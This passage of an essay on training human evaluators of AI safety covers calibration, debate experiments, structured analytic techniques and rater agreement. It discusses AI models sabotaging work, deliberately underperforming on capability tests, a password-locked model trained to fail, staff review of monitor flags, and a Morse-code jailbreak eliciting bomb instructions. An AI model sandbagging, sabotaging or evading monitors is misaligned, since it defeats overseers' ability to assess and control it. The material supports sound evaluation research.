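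Experts on a standing panel did worse. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* (2026), panel members predicted the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025. A reader of the institute's post commented that the section has 15 problems, so 33% means five of them, and that the four leading models had already solved three between them. The experts' forecast for 2026 was therefore too low by about three problems. That sounds less dramatic than the percentages, but a result they had expected to take five years still took only a few weeks. In earlier work, the institute found that both experts and superforecasters had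 made similar underestimates on three other benchmarks.

The Forecasting Research Institute found proven forecasters and subject experts about equally accurate on the 38 questions resolved so far from its 2022 tournament, so there is little reason yet to prefer either group when recruiting superjudges.

Benchmark scores from the same year all depend on how fast AI improved that year, so an evaluator who guessed that pace correctly will look skilled on every one. A trainer should spread the questions over several years or compare evaluators only with others who answered the same ones. Skill at forecasting benchmarks also may not carry over to forecasting harms. A transfer test would rank evaluators by their benchmark forecasts, then check whether the ranking predicts their accuracy on consequences, such as how many companies disclose a break-in by an AI agent over the next year. The contrast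 between benchmarks and revenue in Epoch AI's results is a reason not to assume that the skill transfers.

### Questions that experts have already settled

A trainer can also give evaluators questions that specialists have answered, and withhold the answers. Evaluators will often be in this position at work, where the model or the developer has information they lack. Most experiments on human judges of AI use this setup.

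*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested judges on questions about science fiction stories they could not read. In debates, two experts who had read the story argued for different answers and could quote short passages. In consultancies, the judge heard from only one expert, who in half the cases had been told to defend the wrong answer. With human experts, mostly from a university debating team, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. The AI debater was GPT-4, so the paper is now mainly of historical interest. With GPT-4 in place of the human experts, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers, whereas human consultants who defended them fooled the judge 40% of the time.

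The judges gave probabilities, so Michael and colleagues could measure calibration. They sorted the final judgements into ten-point bands and measured the gap between confidence and accuracy in each. The gap averaged 11 points for human debates and 17 for human consultancies, though with only 96 consultancies, some of this is noise. Below 90% confidence, judges tended to be underconfident in human debates and overconfident in human consultancies. At 90% and above, they were overconfident in every condition. When they were at least 95% sure after a human debate, they were right 88% of the time.

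The judges in Michael and colleagues' debate study had better feedback than most evaluators will get. While choosing a probability, they could see how it would score if either answer were correct, and they learned the right answer after each debate. They were still overconfident when they felt nearly certain. The study had no group without feedback, so the judges might have done worse without it.

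This overconfidence lowered their logarithmic scores. On the version used here, higher is better, and someone who always says 50% scores −1. Judges of human consultancies averaged −1.24, or about −1.04 without the penalty for taking longer. They picked the right answer three times in four, but they were so confident in some of their wrong answers that they would have scored slightly better by saying 50% every time.

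A trainer could teach rules aimed at some of these mistakes. In a quarter of the debates that judges got wrong, they stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. In another 8%, they stopped immediately after changing their minds. Michael and colleagues propose making judges wait at least one more round in both cases. A reviewer of a safety case could follow the same rule by asking for one more reply from the developer's critics before signing.

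Later experiments have mostly favoured debate over consultancy, but by varying amounts. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) found that the accuracy and Brier scores of 21 human judges varied less in debates than in consultancies. Judges differed most when a single expert defended a wrong answer. If that variation reflects skill and not luck, such cases would be the best for picking out superjudges.

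Judges in those experiments had little reason to prefer either answer at the start. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) instead chose people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 and had them assess factual claims about it. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after AI debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy. They also report that judges' confidence matched their correctness better with debate, while consultancy tended to raise confidence whether or not the judge was right.

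The newest experiment was closer to a transfer test. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used obscure scientific and technological developments and arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false general belief, for example that supersonic airliners never existed. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate by Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. The rise is statistically significant, but judging by the percentages, only about 92 people took part in this condition, so their final accuracy is not clearly better than guessing.

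In another condition, participants read a debate about one aspect of a topic and then answered a question about a different aspect. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the question they had answered beforehand. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit transfers, because accuracy was almost the same as when people were asked about the debated statement itself. But the result is not significantly above chance, and the margin of error for the difference between the two conditions runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better, so the data fit full transfer and no transfer about equally well. The test also measured what people had come to believe about a topic rather than whether they had become better judges.

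Carro and colleagues pooled two of the conditions and found that participants' confidence was somewhat informative. They were right 61% of the time overall, and 75% of the time when they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. If those ratings were probabilities, participants were overconfident in these judgements by at least ten points. But the scale ran from "not at all confident" to "extremely confident", so it is unclear what they meant by 85, and a trainer should ask for a probability instead.

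### When checking makes people more certain

In one experiment, checking what a model told them made evaluators more confident in wrong answers. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, hired 106 British freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions each on surgery, contract law, evidence law and translation from Lojban, an invented language. The participants first gave a probability. They then read GPT-4's answer, knowing it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and revised their probability. They revised it again after about 20 minutes of online research. Half of them also received a list of research questions GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

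Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after reading it, and more confident again after the research, even when the answer was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research was of some use. But participants ended up right 73% of the time with the research questions and 74% without them, while GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so they would have done at least as well by skipping the research and accepting every answer. One participant who became more confident in a wrong answer "saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer".

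Finding nothing against an answer is some evidence for it, but often very little, as when a search finds only 20% of planted sabotage. The research in this experiment may well have been that weak. For the questions GPT-4 had answered wrongly, experts judged that only 39% of its research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an influential 2022 experiment in which people working with a language model did better than either the model or people alone. On the factual questions, people did best when they did not converse with the model, and each extra exchange was associated with a slightly lower chance of being right. This suggests that many of them answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest, although harder questions may also have led to longer conversations, which would produce the same pattern.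 Accepting the model's answers in this way gets good scores as long as the model is usually right, but it provides no protection against a model that is wrong about something important.

A practice set can reward the same habit. If 75% of the model's answers are right, a trainee who writes 75% beside every answer will be perfectly calibrated, like evaluator A earlier. Recchia and colleagues recommend comparing any method of oversight with accepting the model's answers, and trainers should compare their trainees' judgements with the same baseline. Trainers should also include topics on which the model is usually wrong.

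Experts' answer keys have weaknesses too. The debaters in Michael and colleagues' experiment considered about one question in ten completely ambiguous. Specialists can usually agree on an answer only when a question is fairly settled, and evaluators' hardest questions are the ones on which specialists disagree. A transfer test could use questions that were disputed when the evaluator answered them and later settled by an experiment, such as whether a particular model helps novices with laboratory work.

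### Which way the errors run

If evaluators always erred in the same direction, a trainer could simply tell them to adjust. The evidence so far points in several directions.

People who judge a model's individual answers tend to trust them too much, as in Recchia and colleagues' experiment, and to be overconfident when they feel nearly certain. People who forecast AI capabilities have more often guessed too low, with exceptions such as the SWE-bench forecast. The blogger at Planned Obsolescence, who took part in the 2025 survey, found that her forecasts were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue.

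People overestimate how much AI helps them in their own work. In a METR trial in early 2025, 16 software developers overestimated AI's effect on their working time by an average of 40 percentage points. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who said that AI tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable (the median varied with the wording) and had tripled their speed. METR could not check most of these answers. Of the seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions, METR could see the public output of two and was confident that both had exaggerated.

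METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR leans towards thinking they knew about the 40-point gap and corrected for it. It also considers that they may have overcorrected, as the eight experts on overconfidence did in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's study, or that their work is different. It recommends defining the quantity more carefully and asking managers or productivity researchers instead of the workers, though nobody has yet shown that managers give better calibrated answers. METR also wants to question the same people again and compare their forecasts (a median of 2.5 times the value by March 2027) with what they report then. That would test whether people are consistent, but both answers could be inflated.

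Reviewers who trust a developer's safety case too much can let false claims through, and those who forecast capabilities too low will think the model is less dangerous than it is. Both errors favour approval. Overestimating how much AI raises productivity has the opposite effect, because it makes AI seem to be speeding up AI research more than it is. A trainer who tells everyone to worry more would therefore make some of the reviewers' judgements worse.

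The forecasting results are also limited evidence about calibration, because the published comparisons are mostly of medians. A forecaster whose median turns out too low is not overconfident if she gave a wide range that included the result. The comparisons also cover a few years of unusually fast progress, so an evaluator who concludes from them that she should always guess higher will guess too high as soon as progress slows.

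### A practice set

An organisation could combine all these kinds of question. The table describes a set for one trainee, who gives a probability for each item. Where the overall proportion is known, the last column shows the Brier score the trainee would get by giving that proportion as the probability for every item.

| Claim to judge | Items | Proportion true | Source of the answer | Feedback | Score to beat |
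|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This transcript contains sabotage | 60 | 50% | Organisers planted it | Same day | 0.250 |
| This transcript contains sabotage (routine work) | 200 | 2% | Organisers planted it | End of the week | 0.020 |
| The model's technical answer is correct | 60 | 75% overall, under 50% on some topics | Specialists | Same day | 0.188 |
| A model will reach a stated score by a stated date | 40 | Unknown | Published evaluation | One to six months | The group's median forecast |

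This takes about 50 hours, at five minutes for a transcript, 20 for a technical answer and 15 for a forecast. The Hubbard course takes three or four hours. The trainee should know the approximate proportions for the transcripts, as she would from experience in a real job, but not the topics on which the model is usually wrong. She should be free to write 0.1% as well as 1%, because routine transcripts warrant small probabilities. After each batch, she sees a calibration graph for each row, along with her resolution and logarithmic score.

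Even 50 hours give only a rough estimate of how well one trainee detects sabotage. If she catches 24 of the 30 sabotaged transcripts in the first row, her true detection rate could be anywhere from about 61% to 92%. The second row contains only four sabotaged transcripts, which is too few to estimate her rate. To find out how much sabotage people miss when it is rare, the organisers would have to pool the results of 30 trainees, who would see 120 sabotaged transcripts between them.

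The organisers should keep back a third of the material for a transfer test. A different team should write the sabotage in it, and the technical answers should come from fields the training did not cover. The organisers should then randomly assign evaluators to train or wait, and test everyone on the reserved items several months later. These items should include easy ones, to show whether the training merely lowered confidence. The organisers should also score each row separately, because Kelly and Mandel found no link between improvement on one kind of question and on another. If trained evaluators do better at finding new kinds of sabotage but no better at forecasts, their employer should rely on the training for finding sabotage but not for forecasting.

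## Carrying structured analytic techniques over from intelligence work

Evaluators can practise on planted flaws and short-range forecasts, but they also need a way to reason about cases whose answers they may never learn. Intelligence analysts often face such cases, and their agencies teach them structured analytic techniques, which are written, step-by-step procedures that make an analyst's assumptions, alternatives and inferences visible. Some help analysts examine their evidence, some help them challenge a view they already hold, and some help them imagine new possibilities.

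American intelligence agencies adopted structured analytic techniques widely after failing to foresee the attacks of September 11, 2001, and wrongly judging that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) recounts that reviews of these failures led to a 2004 law requiring the agencies to use such techniques.

Structured analytic techniques target particular habits of thought. In *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a report from the research institute RAND, Artner, Girven and Bruce (2017) name four that matter most in intelligence work, and all four have counterparts in AI safety. An evaluator who believes a model is harmless may look only for evidence that it is (confirmation bias). She may start from the previous model's risk rating and barely adjust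 it (anchoring), or go along with her team to avoid conflict (groupthink). She may also assume that a model behaves well for the reasons a person would, much as intelligence analysts tend to assume that foreign leaders would act as their own leaders would (mirror imaging).

### The key assumptions check

In a key assumptions check, the evaluator lists what must be true for a judgement to hold and examines each item. Artner and colleagues describe a CIA paper built around such a check. Its analysts identified four assumptions behind a widely shared judgement. For each, they weighed the evidence for and against, noted what they did not know, and worked out what would follow if it were wrong. They also looked for signs that an assumption had once been true but no longer was. An appendix recorded their confidence in each assumption, including any dissent, and how much the conclusion depended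 on that assumption.

This treatment would suit the internal coding model from the first section. The developer's argument assumes that staff look carefully at whatever the monitor flags. Staff dealt with every flag last month, which supports the assumption, but they spent a median of only 20 seconds on each, which counts against it. The evidence also has a gap, because nobody has planted a sabotaged change to see whether staff would notice. If they would not, how much the monitor catches hardly matters. The assumption may also no longer hold, because the monitor now raises 400 flags a day, up from 30 when the developer wrote its argument.

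The check cannot help with an assumption that nobody thinks to list, and it does not produce a number. But it helps the evaluator decide where to spend her time, and in this case it points to an experiment that would take a day.

### Competing explanations for a low test score

The best-known technique comes from Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran. In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* (1999), he argues that analysts tend to pick the explanation they find most plausible, collect evidence that fits it, and stop. They overlook that most of this evidence would fit other explanations equally well. His eight-step remedy is to test all the reasonable explanations against the same evidence at the same time.

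Suppose a new model solves 10% of the problems on a hacking test, when testers expected about 40% based on its general ability. The obvious conclusion is that its hacking ability is not dangerous.

The evaluator first lists the possible explanations, preferably with a group of people who think differently from one another. The main reason for the low score could be that the model lacks the capability, that the testers prompted it poorly, that it underperformed deliberately, or that the test is faulty. Heuer warns against discarding an explanation because nobody has found evidence for it, especially deception, which leaves little evidence when done well. The evaluator should therefore keep deliberate underperformance on the list until she has looked for it properly.

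The other explanations are realistic too. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda drawn up around a conference of more than 100 participants, says that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. It mentions a system that reliably gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, a flaw people discovered only after the system's release. It also says that benchmarks and audits often fail to separate real capabilities from quirks of the test.

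In step two, the evaluator lists the evidence, including her own assumptions and anything she would expect to see but does not. In step three, she puts the explanations across the top of a matrix and the evidence down the side. She works row by row, marking each item as consistent (+), inconsistent (−) or strongly inconsistent (− −) with each explanation.

| Evidence | Lacks the capability | Poorly prompted | Underperformed deliberately | Faulty test | Does it discriminate? |
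|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model solved 10% of the problems | + | + | + | + | No |
| It solved only 12% after a second team spent a week improving the prompts and tools | + | − | + | + | Yes |
| Human specialists solved 90% of the problems in the same setup | + | + | + | − − | Yes, strongly |
| The model solved 45% of similar problems presented as routine bug-fixing | − | + | + | + | Yes |
| Its written reasoning never mentions failing on purpose | + | + | − | + | Weakly |
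| **Total of minuses** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **2** | |

Evidence discriminates between explanations if it is more likely under some than under others. The low score does not discriminate, because all four explanations account for it. In step four, the evaluator removes the row for the low score and any others that do not discriminate, and rewords explanations that have turned out to be vague.

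Step five is to try to disprove each explanation. The one with the fewest minuses is probably the most likely. Pluses count for much less, because it is easy to find evidence that fits almost any explanation. Here the faulty-test explanation has the most minuses, and the other three, including a reassuring one and an alarming one, are tied.

In step six, she asks how much the result depends on one or two items of evidence, and what would follow if they were wrong. In step seven, she reports how likely each explanation is, not only the leading one. In step eight, she names future observations that would show events taking a different course, such as a member of the public getting the released model to break into a test system.

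### From the matrix to a probability

A manager cannot work out from the minuses whether the chance of deliberate underperformance is 1% or 40%. The minuses don't show how common each explanation was to begin with, and they show only crudely how strongly each item counts against it. Mandel and colleagues show how much the result can depend on which marks analysts choose. Suppose three analysts agree that five findings count weakly against one explanation and three findings count more heavily against another. They all give the first explanation five minuses. But if one analyst uses the double minus readily and another is reluctant to use it, the three totals for the second explanation could be six, five and three. One analyst would then rank it behind the first explanation, one would rank them equal and one would rank it ahead, although all three agree about the evidence.

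Heuer allows analysts to replace the marks with numbers. For each cell, the evaluator estimates a likelihood, which here means the probability of seeing that evidence if the explanation were true. She also needs a prior, the probability she gave each explanation before seeing the evidence. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of explanation $H_i$ after evidence $E_1, \dots, E_n$:

$$P(H_i \mid E_1,\dots,E_n) = \frac{P(H_i)\prod_{j} P(E_j \mid H_i)}{\sum_{k} P(H_k)\prod_{j} P(E_j \mid H_k)}$$

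She multiplies the numbers in each column, then divides each product by the sum of all four products. The low score has no row below because it is what the explanations are meant to explain. The numbers are invented.

| | Lacks the capability | Poorly prompted | Underperformed deliberately | Faulty test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 60% | 25% | 3% | 12% |
| 12% after better prompting | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
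| Specialists solved 90% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| 45% on routine bug-fixing | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| No mention of failing on purpose | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Product of the column | 0.0432 | 0.0200 | 0.0058 | 0.0027 |
| **Probability** | **60%** | **28%** | **8%** | **4%** |

The three explanations for the low score were tied, but now have probabilities of 60%, 28% and 8%. A manager who takes the score as proof that the model is harmless has at least a 36% chance of being wrong, because the model has the capability under either of the last two explanations, that the testers prompted it poorly or that it held back.

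The result depends heavily on the prior. A colleague who accepts every likelihood in the table but starts with 50%, 20%, 20% and 10% would finish with 41% for deliberate underperformance and 39% for a lack of capability. Ideally, both would take their priors from a record of what caused earlier low scores. Without such a record, they should show readers how the result changes with the prior.

Step six also becomes more useful with numbers. The evaluator gave a model without the capability only a 10% chance of doing so well on routine bug-fixing. If those problems were easier than the ones on the test, 40% might be fairer, and the probability that the model lacks the capability would rise from 60% to 86%. So her best next step is to have specialists compare the difficulty of the two sets of problems. She should also check that no two rows repeat the same evidence, because multiplying the likelihoods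 assumes that the items are independent once she knows which explanation is true. Results from two prompting teams that used the same tools, for example, would not be independent.

### Devil's advocacy

Devil's advocacy is for teams that already agree. According to Knowt's *Analytic Techniques Review*, a set of study notes, the advocate sets out the team's main judgement, the assumptions behind it and the supporting evidence, then picks one or more assumptions to challenge. She looks for weak evidence, gaps and possible deception, and presents the best case she can for another conclusion. The team then has to answer her or change its judgement.

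Suppose the team has concluded that the model lacks the capability. The advocate attacks the assumption that the second team's week of work was a serious attempt to elicit the capability. She finds that the second team changed the prompts but kept most of the original tools, and she argues that a criminal group would spend months on the problem. Her colleagues can commission a longer attempt or lower their confidence from 60%.

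Experiments give little reason to rely on devil's advocacy. Artner and colleagues cite academic studies in which it did not necessarily make people re-examine their assumptions and sometimes made them more confident in the view they already preferred. Perhaps people who have defeated an argument that nobody believed feel that their own view has passed a test. A team that uses the technique should at least write down its probability estimate before and after. If the estimate moves further towards the original view although the advocate has turned up nothing new, something has gone wrong. If someone on the team really disagrees, they might do the job better.

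### How alike the two jobs are

Training AI evaluators in structured analytic techniques makes sense if their job resembles an intelligence analyst's, if the techniques make analysts more accurate, and if people keep using them afterwards.

AI safety evaluation is fairly similar to intelligence analysis. Evaluators and analysts both judge from incomplete evidence, some of it from people with an interest in the conclusion. They have to consider deception, they write for busy decision-makers, and they often don't learn whether they were right.

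But an evaluator can run experiments, which an analyst studying a foreign government can seldom do. Three of the four discriminating rows in the matrix come from decisions to improve the prompts, give the test to specialists or disguise the problems as routine work. Evaluators may find a matrix most useful for choosing the next experiment. That could make analysis of competing hypotheses more valuable in AI safety than in the intelligence work Heuer designed it for, but it also makes any record of the technique's success or failure in intelligence a less reliable guide.

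Organisations can also borrow structured techniques from fields other than intelligence. The Singapore Consensus says that such techniques are often necessary for assessing risks that have not yet materialised. Engineers use them in nuclear safety, cybersecurity and flight control, but as of 2025 they were "not yet widely used in AI risk assessment". Its examples include scenario analysis, probabilistic risk assessment, the Delphi method for gathering expert opinion, and diagrams that trace how a failure could start and spread, but none of the three procedures described above. It therefore supports structured methods in general, but gives an organisation no particular reason to choose the ones that intelligence agencies teach.

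### The evidence on accuracy

Heuer called the analysis of competing hypotheses a "proven process", and the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009) described it as highly effective when there is a lot of data to absorb. Mandel and colleagues point out that the primer cites no evidence for this.

After interviewing managers, analysts and methods specialists in 2014, Artner and colleagues concluded that American intelligence agencies had made little effort to find out whether structured analytic techniques improved analysis. None of the agencies covered by the interviews routinely measured how often analysts used the techniques or what difference they made. Heuer himself had said in 2009 that no part of the intelligence community had the authority or the money to test them systematically.

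RAND found few earlier experiments, and their results were mixed. In work published by a military intelligence college in 2000, structured hypothesis testing markedly improved analysts' accuracy in one experiment and had little effect in another. A 2004 experiment found that analysis of competing hypotheses reduced confirmation bias only among people with no professional background in intelligence. That might be mildly good news for AI evaluators, most of whom have no such background, but the finding concerns bias, not accuracy. Two experiments that Philip Tetlock described in 2005 found that developing scenarios made predictions less accurate. Heuer and his co-author Randolph Pherson replied that agencies use scenarios to prepare policymakers for several futures, not to predict which will happen.

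Mandel and colleagues ran a more direct test with 50 British intelligence analysts, who had 14 months' experience on average. They randomly assigned half to be trained in the analysis of competing hypotheses and to follow its eight steps. The other half had not yet taken the training. All 50 estimated the probability that a captured man belonged to each of four fictional tribes. They were told each tribe's share of the population, how common 12 attributes were in each tribe, and which of those attributes the man had.

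Bayes' rule gives correct probabilities of 8%, 15%, 46% and 31% for the four tribes, assuming that the attributes were independent within each tribe. On average, the trained analysts' probabilities were off by 26 percentage points and the untrained analysts' by 21. Random numbers would have been off by 33. The trained group was also no better at ranking the tribes by likelihood.

The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant, so the experiment is weak evidence that the technique does harm. It is stronger evidence against a large benefit, because the margin of error runs from the trained group being 2 points more accurate to 11 points less accurate.

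The task also shows why it matters that none of the eight steps requires an analyst to consider prior probabilities. Based on the 12 attributes alone, the man's most likely tribe is the Acanda, with a probability of about 36%. Taking into account that only 5% of the population are Acanda lowers this to 8%.

The trained analysts were, however, much better at judging which attributes helped to identify the tribe. All the participants rated how useful each attribute was, and the average correlation between these ratings and a measure of the attributes' actual usefulness was 0.68 for the trained group and 0.17 for the others. So the technique seems to teach people to recognise evidence that discriminates, which is the purpose of the matrix's last column, but the trained analysts did not turn this knowledge into better probabilities.

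Defenders of the technique can fairly object that real intelligence questions do not come with exact percentages. Mandel and colleagues answer that a method that fails on a tidy problem is unlikely to succeed on a messy one. That is reasonable for weighing evidence, but their experiment did not test coming up with hypotheses, which may matter more. The participants already had the complete list of possible tribes, so the experiment could not show whether the technique helps people think of explanations they would have missed. An evaluator gains a lot from listing a faulty test as a possible explanation if they would never otherwise have considered it. The untrained group was also told to consider all the hypotheses, say which information was most diagnostic and explain why they rejected the alternatives, so the experiment compared the full eight steps with something like a one-sentence version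 of them.

RAND's own pilot study modestly supports the idea that the techniques broaden people's thinking. Artner and colleagues read 63 intelligence documents and found that those written with structured techniques generally covered a wider range of outcomes. The others were mostly based on the assumption that current trends would continue. But the reviewers did not check which documents proved accurate, and considering more outcomes does not help unless the analyst also gives them sensible probabilities.

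### Biases that run both ways

Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock argued in 2018 that structured analytic techniques treat biases as if they ran in only one direction. A technique that reduces overconfidence may overshoot and produce underconfidence, and an agency that measures neither will not notice. This is a real danger in intelligence work, where analysts' forecasts have already tended to be underconfident. Calibration courses that mostly lower confidence have the same weakness.

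Analysts in the tribes experiment overshot. The man had to belong to exactly one tribe, so each analyst's four probabilities should have added up to 100%. They averaged 154% in the untrained group and 177% in the trained group. Chance could explain the difference between the groups, but not the excess over 100% in both. People often assign a possibility more total probability when it is split into parts. A technique that leads them to take more alternatives seriously may therefore also lead them to overestimate each one.

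An evaluator who considers the four explanations of the low score one at a time could easily write 70%, 50%, 30% and 20%, which add up to 170%. If her report then quotes only the 30% for deliberate underperformance, readers will be more alarmed than they should be. Dividing each number by the total gives 41%, 29%, 18% and 12%. In Mandel and colleagues' data, this correction reduced the average error across all 50 analysts from 23 points to 13, a much larger gain than anyone has shown for the eight steps.

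Some techniques could also make evaluators overconfident, if they raise confidence without also raising accuracy. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008) says that the more techniques analysts use, the more confidence they will have in their assessments.

### Use after training

Ten years after the 2004 law, most of the documents that Artner and colleagues read showed no sign of a structured technique.

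| Sample | Documents | No sign of a technique |
|---|---|---|
| CIA assessments, July 2014 | 29 | 23 |
| National Intelligence Council papers, July 2014 | 14 | 10 |
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency papers on four issues, 2013 | 20 | 12 |

The samples are small, and RAND did not intend them to represent all intelligence work. Some analysts may have used a technique early on without mentioning it. Artner and colleagues think this is unlikely for most of the CIA assessments, because nearly all of them included a note on how the analysts did their research. The researchers also chose long papers from an agency that particularly emphasizes structured techniques, so analysts elsewhere may well have used them less.

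The usual complaint in RAND's interviews was that the techniques take too long, especially near a deadline. Advocates reply that using them early saves editing time later. AI evaluators often work to a release date, so they would probably make the same complaint. Completing a full matrix for every rating of a model's output would be impractical, but it makes more sense for the few judgements on which a release depends. Employers who want evaluators to keep using the matrix should ask to see it.

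### Reasoning that others can inspect

Supporters can concede much of this and still defend the techniques. In *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, Gustafson argues that they are valuable mainly because they make reasoning better, more transparent and easier to defend, even if they improve accuracy only modestly or only in some contexts. A structured assessment leaves a record that colleagues can review, compare with what later happened and learn from.

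This argument applies particularly well to AI safety, because outsiders need to check evaluators' work and often cannot check the outcome. A reader of the likelihood table can object to the 0.1 without rejecting the whole analysis and can see what follows from changing it, neither of which is possible when evaluators write only "we consider the risk very low".

Gustafson also says the discipline reduces the risk of catastrophic misjudgement. That is a claim about accuracy, so it needs the same kind of evidence as the other claims.

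A record is also useful only if it shows how the analyst reached her conclusion, and the tribes experiment casts some doubt on whether it does. Untrained analysts who were better at recognising useful evidence also gave more accurate probabilities, but among analysts who had used the matrix, the two skills were almost unrelated. These analysts may have filled in the matrix carefully and then arrived at their probabilities in some other way. Mandel and colleagues had not expected this result and say someone should try to reproduce it.

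Heuer's instructions allow the same problem. He writes, "You, not the matrix, must make the decision," and says an analyst who disagrees with her matrix should add the factors she left out. This is sensible advice, but it also lets her add rows until the matrix supports her view. A reviewer can guard against this by asking for dated versions of the matrix. If the evaluator fills in the likelihoods before an experiment's results arrive, she cannot choose likelihoods to suit those results.

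### Adding forecasts to the techniques

RAND returned to the subject in May 2026 with *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026), which proposes combining forecasting methods with the structured techniques that analysts already use, such as scenario planning and red teaming (playing the adversary). Forecasters would contribute precisely worded questions, probabilities and ways of expressing uncertainty. The proposal is meant to supplement the existing techniques.

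Unlike the matrix, forecasting provides a numerical estimate and a way to check how accurate it was. The psychologist Barbara Mellers argued in a National Academies publication that intelligence agencies cannot judge new tools or training without a quantitative measure of accuracy.

The low test score shows how the two could be combined. The evaluator plans to train the model briefly on 100 solved problems and then repeat the test. First, she estimates the chance that the trained model will solve more than 30% of the test problems. She might say 10% if it lacks the capability, 80% if the testers had prompted it poorly, 60% if it had been holding back and 20% if the test is faulty. Weighting these estimates by the probabilities in the table gives an overall forecast of about 34%. She now has a practice question drawn from the matrix and her own work, and she will have the answer within a week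 or so. After forty such forecasts, she will know something about her calibration.

RAND has tried a similar combination on an AI question, though not to train evaluators. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, a project with the forecasting site Metaculus, describes a five-step process involving subject experts, forecasters and the people who will use the results. One example question is how the AI landscape will change now that companies have released AI agents as desktop products.

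### A trial with AI evaluators

None of the experiments described above tested AI evaluators. A trial would be easier to run in AI safety than in intelligence, because researchers can create cases with known answers. For the low-score problem, they could prepare a model that lacks the capability, a capable model with bad prompts, a capable model trained to fail unless it sees a password, and a test with a corrupted answer key. They should make some causes rarer than others and tell the participants roughly how rare, so that participants have to take priors into account.

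The researchers could then randomly assign evaluators to four groups. One would work unaided, one would get only the list of four explanations, one would fill in Heuer's matrix, and one would add likelihoods and priors. Everyone would give a probability for each explanation, and the researchers would compare the groups' Brier scores, calibration and time taken. If the evaluators with only the list did as well as those with the matrix, an employer could replace the course with a checklist.

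## What agreement between evaluators measures

When an organisation has no known answers to check its evaluators against, it can compare their ratings with each other. Inter-rater reliability is the degree to which different evaluators give the same items the same ratings, or at least rank them in the same order. If it is high, other evaluators with the same instructions would probably have reached much the same result.

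Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, set conditions for measuring agreement between raters. The raters must work independently and follow the same instructions, and the items should be roughly a random sample of the material. If raters discussed items in an alignment session, their ratings of those items are not independent. A set of clear-cut examples is not a random sample, and raters will agree about those examples more often than about their ordinary work.

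### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percentage agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same label, such as the share of a model's outputs that two evaluators both label safe or both label unsafe.

| | Second evaluator: safe | Second evaluator: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First evaluator: safe | 90 | 4 | 94 |
| First evaluator: unsafe | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

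The two evaluators agree on 92% of the outputs, but each calls nearly everything safe, so they would agree on most outputs even without reading them.

Cohen's kappa, which is for two raters and unordered categories, adjusts for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If the evaluators assigned their labels at random, both would say "safe" for 0.94 × 0.94 = 88.4% of outputs and "unsafe" for 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.4%, so $p_e$ is about 0.887. Kappa is then (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29. This means the evaluators have 29% fewer disagreements than random labelling would produce (8 rather than about 11.3).

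If they had agreed on 46 safe and 46 unsafe outputs, with the 8 disagreements again split evenly, kappa would have been 0.84. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) shows the same effect with two vets who examined dogs' eyes to judge whether the dogs should breed. The vets agreed on 88% of left eyes, but kappa was only 0.18 because they passed nearly all the eyes. When the researchers altered the data so that about half the eyes failed but agreement stayed at 88%, kappa rose to 0.77.

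Some statisticians conclude that kappa is at fault. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* points out that raters may call most cases safe because they correctly see that most are, and that kappa does not account for this expertise. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) recommend Gwet's AC1, which assumes much less chance agreement when one category dominates. For the 100 outputs, AC1 is 0.91.

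But Zec and colleagues' own data give a reason to keep kappa. Three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials by design, with 72% agreement, a kappa of 0.23 and an AC1 of 0.78. The researchers mention that the evaluators did not know enough to recognise the less common designs. The low kappa was a sign of this problem, which anyone who looked only at AC1 would have missed.

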